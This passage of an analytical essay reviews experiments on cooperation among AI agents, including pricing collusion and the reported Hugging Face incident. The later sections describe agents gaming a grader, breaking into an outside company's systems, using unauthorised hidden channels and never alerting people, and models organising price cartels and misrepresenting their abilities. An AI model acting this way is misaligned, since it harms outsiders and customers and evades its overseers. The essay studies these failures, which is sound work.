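Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways while keeping the same models and games. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. If both players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its partner 2, cooperating always earns 2 and defecting always earns 1.

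A mediator can have a similar effect without transferring points between players. It announces in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate their decision to it, and that if only one does, it will defect for that player. If the partner delegates, a player gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing, and delegating is never worse than the alternatives.

In the other two arrangements, models either played repeatedly with the same partner or met a new partner every round and saw a record of that partner's recent behaviour. The chance of another round was 0.8, well above the 0.5 needed to sustain cooperation with these payoffs. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

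| Arrangement | Average with equal numbers of each model | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with one partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation, but everyone defecting is also stable under each of them, so the differences in results come from how well the models used them. Contracts and mediators leave a simple final choice. With reputation, a player has to guess from another player's history how that player will act, and more history made the results worse. The models even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one with no record. Tewolde warns that this may be a fault of the design, because the agents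 had no way to agree on what a good reputation was.

Contracts raised total earnings but did not divide them evenly. Claude earned only 0.56 on average, while the non-reasoning version of Gemini earned 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice. Contracts and mediators also need someone to enforce them, so the cooperation they produce does not, strictly speaking, emerge by default. Repeated interaction needs no enforcer and occurs wherever two agents keep doing business.

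A follow-up experiment tested whether models cooperate with partners that resemble them, as the argument from shared weights would predict. According to Tewolde, cooperation generally rose with the similarity score that the experimenters gave the models. But the models responded in much the same way to random scores, and they tended to overestimate their similarity to other models. In the earlier calculation for a one-round dilemma, cooperating with a copy made sense only if the copy would make the same choice more than about 71% of the time. These models seem to judge that probability poorly, and someone could exploit them with a false score.

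### What happens when the winners multiply

The selection results in the table appear to strongly support the optimists. Tewolde and colleagues began with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps in which each model's share grew or shrank according to its payoff. Without any mechanism, GPT-4o died out because it occasionally cooperated. With repetition, a mediator or contracts, cooperation became nearly universal.

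Much of this rise came from removing models that had not understood the rules. GPT-4o earned only 0.24 with a mediator, while the two versions of Gemini earned over 0.85. Selection could choose only among six fixed models, so it did not create new cooperative behaviour, but it did show that selection can favour cooperators once the rules reward them. The calculation left out reputation because the method could not handle changing partners. An open market, where agents keep meeting strangers, looks more like the reputation case than like repeated play with the same partners.

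Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had already combined reputation with selection, using models that are now long out of date. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and took turns giving to one another. The recipient got two units for every unit given, and no agent met the same partner twice. A donor could see what its partner had last given and what earlier agents in the chain had given. An agent would finish the 12 rounds with 30,720 units on average if everyone always gave everything, and with 10 if nobody gave.

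Vallinder and Hughes had language-model agents play a game over ten generations, with five runs for each model. After each game, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' written strategies before writing their own. Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined slightly in all five with GPT-4o. In several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation rose and then collapsed.

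The outcome of Claude's runs seems to have depended on how generous the first generation was. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their units in the three runs that succeeded, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern matches the theory of reciprocity, which predicts that reciprocators do well only where there are enough of them. When donors could also pay to reduce a partner's wealth, Claude's agents rarely did and became even richer. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

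Whether selection caused the growth is less clear. The more generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations of Claude's best run and two of GPT-4o's. But Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so the rewriting itself may have raised donations. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they would need another experiment to rule this out. Pilgrim and colleagues addressed the same problem in their market by including a control group without selection. Accuracy in that group rose from 38% to 67%, but with only ten runs, that could be chance.

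### Aggressive and cooperative strategies in repeated play

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned these into code. Populations of 12 players met in matches of 1,000 rounds. At each step, the experimenters cloned one player, with high scorers more likely to be chosen, and the clone replaced a random player. The clone inherited the original player's attitude, and the process stopped when only one attitude was left. They ran the process 100 times for each setting.

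Aggressive strategies from GPT-4o took over in 13% to 19% of runs that began with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, depending on the style of prompt. They would have taken over in a third of runs if the attitudes made no difference. Cooperative and neutral strategies behaved almost identically, and both mostly copied their partner's last move.

But when eight of the 12 players began as aggressive, using GPT-4o's strategies and the standard prompt, aggression won 66% of the time, almost exactly its starting share. Aggressive strategies earned 1.81 a round against each other and a little over 2 against the rest, while cooperative ones earned 1.55 against aggressors and about 3 against everyone else. With eight aggressors, two cooperators and two neutral players, each type earns about 1.94 a round on average, so chance decides which will spread. Cooperators earn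 more than aggressors when there are fewer aggressors, and less when there are more.

Aggressive strategies did better when some moves were made in error. Among Claude's strategies under one prompt, aggressive ones took over 16% of balanced populations without errors and 37% when the experimenters reversed 10% of moves at random. Willis and colleagues suggest this happens because the other players can't tell whether a defection was deliberate. Tit-for-tat suffered from the same weakness when Knight and colleagues added errors to Axelrod's tournament.

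*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments in which whole models competed. The main series started with two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten classic programs, which played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With those payoffs, cooperation needs at least a 0.5 chance of another round. After each of five phases, types with above-average scores gained copies and the others lost them.

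When that chance was 0.9, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated 88% of the time and grew from two copies to three, while a program that inferred its opponent's strategy grew to seven. When the chance was 0.25, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2% of the time and grew from two copies to 16. A version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting took the other eight places. GPT-4o mini still cooperated 96% of the time and died out.

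This matches the theory well, but the evidence is stronger for the highest and lowest chances of another round than for those in between. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of the main conditions only once, and rounding hid small advantages. A type with two copies would normally gain a third only if its score was about 12% above average, which may be why the population did not change when the chance of another round was 0.75.

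### Why larger groups did worse

Reciprocity is easier in pairs than in larger groups. The later study *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 people who each chose a model and told it to act either selfishly or for the group. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model had written hundreds of strategies in advance for three games: a public goods game, a game in which half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, and a game of harvesting from a shared stock. Players knew how many others had cooperated in the last round, but not which ones.

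After each generation, people compared their results with someone else's and tended to copy that person's model and instruction if those had earned more. The table gives averages from the end of 100 runs of 2,000 generations each. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total and 100% at the best.

| Game | Cooperative instructions, groups of 4 | Cooperative instructions, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
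|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The arithmetic of the public goods game accounts for part of the difference. The multiplier was 2, so a contributed unit returned 0.5 to its owner in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and these cooperators then do very well and attract imitators. If half the population is cooperative, about one in 16 groups of four will be all cooperators, but a group of 64 almost never will be.

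Selfish instructions spread in large groups even though their spread left nobody better off. Simulated customers chose the instructions, which is closer to how a real market would select AI agents than a contest between programs. However, Willis and colleagues deliberately left out communication and reputation, and a player who can't identify a free-rider can't refuse to deal with it. The results also depended on how strongly people favoured the better-paid option, but larger groups remained riskier throughout.

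Small groups did not guarantee cooperation either. In the disaster game, the cooperative strategies kept contributing even when enough others had already done so. These extra contributions helped no one and left the cooperative strategies poorer than the selfish ones. Agents need to recognize when their help is needed as well as be willing to give it.

### A market that pays for useful work

Qi, Su and colleagues, a group based at Harvard and MIT, report a more hopeful result in *Economy of Minds* (2026). They built a market in which agents with limited abilities bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and an agent that completes the task collects a reward. For example, if one agent pays 3 for the first step, and a second pays 5 to continue and finishes the task for a reward of 10, the first gains 2 and the second gains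 5. If the first had left the task in a state where no agent would bid to continue, it would have lost 3.

All the agents ran on the same model and differed in their prompts. Those that ran out of money disappeared, and rich ones were copied with slight changes. Wealth was therefore the measure of success, and more agents came to do work that a later agent could use.

*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports results for a market of agents built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Before training, the market solved 16% of a set of mathematics problems. After training, it solved 44% on average across runs and 57% in its best run. A single agent with the same model and no restrictions solved 52%. The paper compares the single agent with the market's best run, but the market's average was 8 percentage points below the single agent's score.

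The multi-agent system did better on questions about company finances, averaging 52.5% compared with 45% for a single agent. Without auctions, the average fell to 48%, and without new agents to replace bankrupt ones, it fell to 26%. Qi and colleagues also added a generalist that could use every tool. It multiplied briefly and then fell back to one copy, while some kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight copies. This offers some evidence that specialists remain useful even when a generalist is available, although the specialists here were the same model with different instructions.

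This is a doubtful example of cooperation. The agents made no sacrifice, because the next agent paid each one for its contribution. They also had little chance to cheat, since they could not steal money or collect the final reward for a wrong answer. People wrote the market's rules and, as John notes, tested them on societies of only 10 to 17 agents.

Misleading others can be profitable in a market where buyers are easier to fool. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so. The difference between the two markets is close to the one Ely and Szentes describe, in which the outcome depends on what buyers can observe.

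### Teams with a common goal

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that copies of one model that share a goal can serve outsiders worse than a single copy does, even though such copies should be the easiest agents to get to cooperate. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model, wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Any case the software missed was fatal in the exercise. The experimenters asked for software that would catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less per patient.

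No agent or team could both catch 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients and keep the average cost within $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 cases would cost at least $1,445 a patient on average. Staying within $1,000 meant treating at most 14 patients, which would miss at least half the cases. The experiment tested how an agent or a team would balance the two goals.

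With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Each arrangement typically had about 30 runs. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so the gap did not generally grow with capability. A developer could not have predicted the team's behaviour from how safely the model acted alone.

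The programmers kept to their assigned parts. They were less likely than a single agent to test whether the whole program was safe, and when they saw a problem, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as someone else's job. Neither reviewing each other's work nor using a group chat reliably helped. The most effective approach was to put one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change anything, and have the manager write down what the finished system had to achieve.

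These agents followed the manager's plan and did not defect against one another, but the patients would have borne the consequences. High relatedness and a shared purpose may be enough to make a team work smoothly but not to make it treat people well. Developers had trained aligned behaviour into each copy, but that behaviour did not automatically carry over to a team of nine copies.

### Agents that serve different people

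Conflicting interests make coordination harder. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of agents, each serving one user, with a single coordinator that served every user. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, usually 20 times for each scenario and arrangement.

In one setting, four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A coordinator based on Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 64% of the best possible total. A team of Opus 5 agents reached 30% with messaging and 7% without it. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

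Some of the behaviour looks like defection. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back others' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario, because someone had at least decided which jobs mattered. Taking resources that others are wasting is therefore not quite the same as defecting.

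The problem seemed different in the clinic scenarios, where patients with urgent needs contacted a fully booked clinic. An agent could help its patient only by moving someone else's routine appointment and rebooking that person. When information about the urgent patients arrived in pieces, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. In 80% of the cases the team missed, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Opus 5's agents often booked their patient for a later day rather than move an existing appointment.

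Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call. With these instructions, the success rate of Opus 5 teams across all the clinic scenarios rose from about 70% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. A few specific rules improved results where general willingness to cooperate had not, as in Yadav and colleagues' tests of models that were told to cooperate.

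Better communication was less useful than Millidge's argument implies. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams had a success rate of 81% when they could not message one another, compared with about 70% when they could, though they still had shared patient notes. In the computing scenarios, which had no such record, teams that could not message one another did very badly. Agents may need a shared record of the facts and a rule for acting on it more than they need a faster way to communicate.

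Shared weights may help copies of a model cooperate when they should all do the same thing, but they are a handicap when some need to act differently. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents did badly when all of them made the same choice and the group would have gained by splitting up. For the model Sol, giving each agent a different number raised the average number of completed tasks from 6.00 to 7.25 across 24 groups, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Claude Haiku's agents kept choosing the same option in every condition.

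### Whether training in isolation is to blame

*Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper by Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, offers a general explanation for failures like these. The researchers argue that developers train AI as though the world were a fixed source of feedback. But when a powerful system is deployed, people and other systems adapt to it, and the data it learned from no longer describe its situation. The harder developers optimise a system in isolation, the more its success undermines what it has learned. For instance, an agent that has learned to bid from past prices may do well only until sellers learn how it bids.

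Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which several parties settle on one of the stable outcomes available to them. Even with contracts and reputation, at least two outcomes are stable, everyone cooperating and everyone defecting. An agent that has only practised alone has little experience of reaching the better, cooperative one. The researchers propose testing AI with partners that adapt, treating institutions as part of the design, and preserving people's ability to influence what happens.

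The experiments support part of this. Models that were good at individual tasks handled reputation badly, and the models that Srinivasan and colleagues tested chose much less safely in teams than alone. Stronger models did not reliably close the gap, though we would expect them to if cooperation improved with general ability like other skills.

Other results count against this argument. The models in Tewolde and colleagues' games did well with contracts and mediators, and clinic agents needed only a few extra sentences to overtake the coordinator. Both results would be surprising if ordinary training had left the models unable to cooperate. Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of bargaining, promises and betrayal, so their training is less solitary than the argument implies. None of these experiments tested the argument directly by training two otherwise similar models,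 one alone and one among partners that adapt to it, and comparing them in the same games. The evidence for designing better rules is stronger than the evidence that isolated training causes failures to cooperate.

### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

Most of these games are famous, and the models were surely trained on text about them. Willis and colleagues tried to disguise the prisoner's dilemma in stories such as a negotiation over trade rules, but the models apparently recognised it and used textbook strategies. Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that no textbook describes a match that might end at any moment against another language model. They point out that Gemini's cooperation rate fell from 85% to 2% as the expected length of the match fell. This shows adaptation, although textbooks also advise defecting when a game is about to end. The clinic and shared computing budget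 scenarios are less familiar, and agents coordinated badly in them until someone told them how.

The wording of the prompt can change the result as much as the choice of model does. In the populations that began with eight aggressors, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies took over in 66% of runs with the standard prompt, but in only 35% when the prompt described a real-world situation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for academics deciding whether to share their findings, but it stopped refusing when Willis and colleagues changed the academics to commercial engineers. A company's standing instructions could easily affect its agents' behavior more than anything in the structure of the market.

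The agents played for points or simulated money, so defecting lost them nothing real. This matters less in the experiments with selection, because copying works whether or not the agents care about their scores. Those experiments measured success unrealistically, since the experimenters copied agents based on their exact payoffs, whereas real buyers can miss hidden failures, as in the earlier example of the concealing agent. Cooperation that wins in a simulation might therefore lose in a real market.

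The selection experiments copied advice, prompts, attitudes or whole models, but none changed a model's weights. Any tendency to cooperate that the models brought to the game came from their earlier training, so these experiments can show which existing behaviours spread, but not whether competition would have produced them. Willis and colleagues suspect that even their neutral strategies cooperated because the models had been trained to reflect human values.

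Selection on weights might also have side effects that selection on prompts does not, because one change to the weights can alter many kinds of behaviour at once. Pilgrim and colleagues cite El and Zou (2025), who trained agents to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting and found that harmful behaviour also increased. A market that rewarded some unrelated ability could therefore make models more or less cooperative, even if no buyer chose either outcome.

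## Cases where AI agents cooperated at people's expense

Outside the laboratory, pricing is a likely place for AI systems to start cooperating without anyone planning it, because many firms already let software set their prices. Customers would then pay higher prices, as they do with any price-fixing cartel.

### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let simple pricing programs compete repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, estimating the long-run profit from each price and correcting their estimates by trial and error. Nobody told them to avoid competing, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level, the point at which neither seller could earn more by changing its own price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used the same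 market to test language models.

Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. Under the market's demand formula, each earns a profit of 22.3 per period at the competitive price of about 1.47. If both charge 1.92, the price a monopolist who owned both firms would choose, each earns 33.7, and customers pay 31% more and buy 73 units instead of 94. But if one seller cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92, the first earns 41.2 and the other earns 20.1.

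Undercutting therefore gains a seller 7.5 once. If the rival responds with one period of competitive prices, both sellers earn 11.4 less in that period than at the high price. A seller that values next period's profit at more than about two-thirds of this period's does better by keeping the high price. Calvano and colleagues found that their programs had learned strategies of roughly this kind. When one program cut its price, its rival lowered prices too, and the punishment faded over several periods.

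This is direct reciprocity, and it comes close to cooperation by default because the programs learned it with profit as their only reward. The people who bore the cost had no part in the arrangement. But economists have doubted that firms would use Q-learning programs this way, because they need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them.

Learning from profit does not always lead to high prices either. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller wins every customer. They paired each of seven standard learning methods with itself and with every other method, creating 28 markets. After ten million periods, 25 had reached competitive prices. In one of the exceptions, two copies of a method called UCB kept prices close to the maximum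 allowed.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without extra training. Fish and colleagues ran two sellers based on GPT-4 in the market 42 times, for 300 periods each time. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for its next turn. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit but was not told that its rival was a program. The agents could communicate only through the prices they set.

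Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. When the instructions only repeated the goal of profit, the two sellers together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. Prices were lower when the instructions added that a lower price usually sells more. The models could already state this fact when asked, so the extra sentence probably changed which information influenced their pricing. The main results held when Fish and colleagues switched to the much newer GPT-5.2.

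These agents also seemed to reward and punish each other. On average, they responded to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, and the response faded over several periods. To test whether reasoning about price wars kept prices up, Fish and colleagues copied sentences about avoiding price wars from some agents' notes into others', and prices were then substantially higher. But only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so this reasoning can hardly be the whole explanation.

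In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect would persist in markets where sellers differ. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. The researchers made each agent patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
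| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of this fits the theory of repeated games. A short-sighted seller cares little about a price war next period, and a seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot tell when to punish it. The result for three sellers is odder, but it may partly be because prices had more room to rise. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 46% above it with three.

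Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion among AI sellers is fragile. This is more reassuring for markets with many different sellers than for markets where a few firms buy similar pricing agents from the same supplier. They cite Assad and colleagues (2024), who studied real prices and found that pricing algorithms raised margins only when every local competitor used them.

Small choices about how to run an agent can matter as much as the model. In Bichler and colleagues' market, language-model agents that set a new price every period, using the full record of both sellers' prices, kept prices high even though the products were identical. Agents that revised their plans only every 25 or 50 periods, using a summary, moved towards competitive prices when paired with each other. In some mixed pairings, one agent kept returning to a high price and the other learned to price just below it,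 so both charged more than their costs.

A firm that tried several set-ups and kept the most profitable could therefore end up in a cartel that nobody at the firm intended. But its rivals would have to cooperate too. Bichler and colleagues found that language models earned more than learning programs that were slow to adapt, but lost most of that advantage against programs that made full use of their rival's prices. It is hard to say which kind of agent real markets would select.

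### Whether this counts as collusion

Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any above-competitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific meaning in competition law. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm customers whatever the reasoning behind them, and that nobody can verify what human executives are thinking either. Officials may not accept ignorance as an excuse. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, quoted by Fish and colleagues, told a conference in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

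Whatever the law calls it, the sellers *cooperate* if each passes up a profitable price cut because the other does the same. Fish and colleagues' agents seem to meet that test. The UCB programs probably don't, because they learned only from their own profits and ignored the rival's price. They may simply have failed to discover that undercutting was profitable, though their customers would be no better off than if the programs had cooperated.

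Collusion is clearer when agents agree on prices in words. In the competitive version of Vending-Bench, a simulation run by the testing company Andon Labs, AI models manage rival vending machines and can email one another. In one contest, described by Futurism in early 2026, Claude organised a cartel, the price of bottled water rose to $3, and Claude praised its own "pricing coordination". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

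*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than earlier models and made less money. A firm that chose its agents by profit alone might therefore prefer a model more willing to join cartels. But Opus 4.8 also did worse on an unrelated test, so joining fewer cartels may not be why it earned less.

Agents in these cartels also break their agreements. In a later contest reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its two rivals and soon began selling below it. The agents' dishonesty towards one another may partly protect customers, but it isn't a reliable safeguard.

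### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Unlike the sellers, who pursued a goal that someone had given them, these agents did something nobody had asked for. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

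OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. It intended each agent to work alone on one practice target, using one specified weakness. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that the models had solved before.

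On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks found a place where other agents could read what it wrote, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They mainly looked for a general way to get a passing grade on tasks they could not solve.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that project, because many agents hoped to find clues there about how the grading worked. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of those that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began. They got into the company's production systems and obtained some private data. They gained nothing from the attack. They had expected the grader to check how they reached their answers, but OpenAI's version did not.

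Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although it was one of the two models involved. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more trustworthy than the explanations of why agents did things.

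### Work, rules and quarrels

One agent with an unusually large budget became the main organiser. It took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and divided the work into projects. While active, it sent roughly 10% of assignments on the board, and agents that accepted one often passed parts of it on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this organiser. Other agents built shared tools, recruited volunteers or directed parts of the attack.

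The agents also developed rules. "HOLD" was a request to pause, "VETO" blocked a plan, and some shared files had an owner, the only agent supposed to change them. Once, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked for a precedent and announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it put the copy in place, and the owner later thanked it.

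Then an agent accidentally posted under another's name, and some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Nineteen agents had published keys for checking signatures by the end of July 13, and had sent 429 signed messages. Millidge expects AI societies to develop ways of securing trust, and these agents did so within five days. But they had learned about signatures, vetoes and ownership from human writing, so this is weak evidence that competition would produce such institutions.

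The rules often failed. One agent gave other agents about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none replied. Agents overwrote each other's work, and OpenAI quotes one complaining that another had ignored its requests to pause.

However, Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, though an agent could have used everyone else's discoveries while working only on its own task. Agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks, but most shared what they found without asking for anything in return, and explicit trades were rare. In Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games, by contrast, defection was nearly universal.

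### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could crash an agent or destroy its chance of completing its task. The organiser appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to volunteer. At least one volunteer's transcript ends right after its experiment. Another agent agreed to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result could save hundreds of others, and the agent apparently gave in.

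Direct reciprocity cannot explain why many of these agents went on helping when they were about to stop running. An agent in that position has no future dealings to protect, so *w*, the chance of another meeting, is zero, and reciprocity predicts that it will stop helping. Some of the agents described what they were doing as altruistic.

But many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they believed the grader would fail them anyway. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment that ends its run would raise the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each. The others gain 0.3 expected passes in total and the volunteer loses 0.02, so volunteering makes sense if the agent values another's pass more than a fifteenth as much as its own. If its own chance were 50%, it would lose more than the others gained, and it would have reason to refuse even if it valued their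 passes as much as its own.

At least one agent reasoned this way. It had proposed a type of experiment that other agents then carried out on themselves, but it judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit and cancelled its version minutes before submitting its work. Another agent, which had a very large budget left, went ahead with its experiment after others urged it on, reasoning that "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

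Helping others was also a less common reason for joining the attack itself. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully, but the labels suggest that most agents joined because they hoped the attack would help with their own tasks too.

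### How little people came into it

The agents knew that OpenAI had not authorised the attack. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Some agents questioned whether the attack was ethical but usually carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. OpenAI quotes agents that read the board, called the activity unethical and left. One participant in the attack declined to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Another agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A different agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. So the group's rules could protect an outsider if a member happened to object.

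A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases, less than 0.5% of the total, in which an agent considered telling a person, and none did. According to the analysis, some of these agents decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. Some raised the alarm on the message board instead, as though the other agents were the proper authority.

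The agents rarely dealt with anyone they could recognise as a person, which may have mattered. The veto came when someone was about to receive an email, whereas most of the attack involved only machines. If the lack of contact did matter, the norm of fairness towards people that Wang and colleagues describe will do little to protect those whom an agent harms without dealing with them directly.

### Why these agents cooperated

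About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of them shared weights, which is the closest thing AIs have to kinship. They had also learned the same things, which may be why they could understand messages that look too short to make sense. Their interests barely conflicted, because one agent passing didn't make it harder for another to pass, and a trick that worked on every task would have helped them all. Agents that serve competing firms would have much more reason not to cooperate.

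Training probably matters even more. OpenAI teaches its models to work together through an official tool when one agent divides a task among several. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the message board to this training. The company found rare cases in which agents that lacked the tool improvised their own channels during training, and further training reinforced the habit. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but the more serious kinds rose sharply. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reported that agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

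A defender of the claim that cooperation emerges by default could reply that nobody trained the agents to cooperate across separate tasks, and that the behaviour grew because it earned higher scores. This suggests that pressure for results can strengthen cooperation that a developer never wanted. But the pressure acted on models that had already learned to collaborate, and it came from a developer's grading, not from a market or a struggle to survive. To separate the effect of the grading from that of the earlier learning, someone would have to train a similar model without the collaboration tool and see whether its agents still sought each other out. OpenAI describes no such comparison.

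The incident shows that AIs can cooperate closely with one another without cooperating with people, though not that cooperation among AIs arises by default. The agents kept promises, respected property and took risks for their peers, and in the same week they broke into the systems of a company that had done nothing to them.

The agents' treatment of outsiders seems to have depended heavily on the safeguards and software around them. The test ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with those products' standard instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on July 25. In Boudry's terms, this resembles a breeder removing a dangerous line. But OpenAI was slow to notice the problem, since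 one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May.

Other developers are also teaching agents to collaborate. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that he was "not so surprised" by what OpenAI's agents did, because the whole industry is moving towards agents that work together. His company hosts spaces where people can send their agents to a shared message board. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. That could make another swarm less likely, but developers will also have to teach agents when to involve a person.
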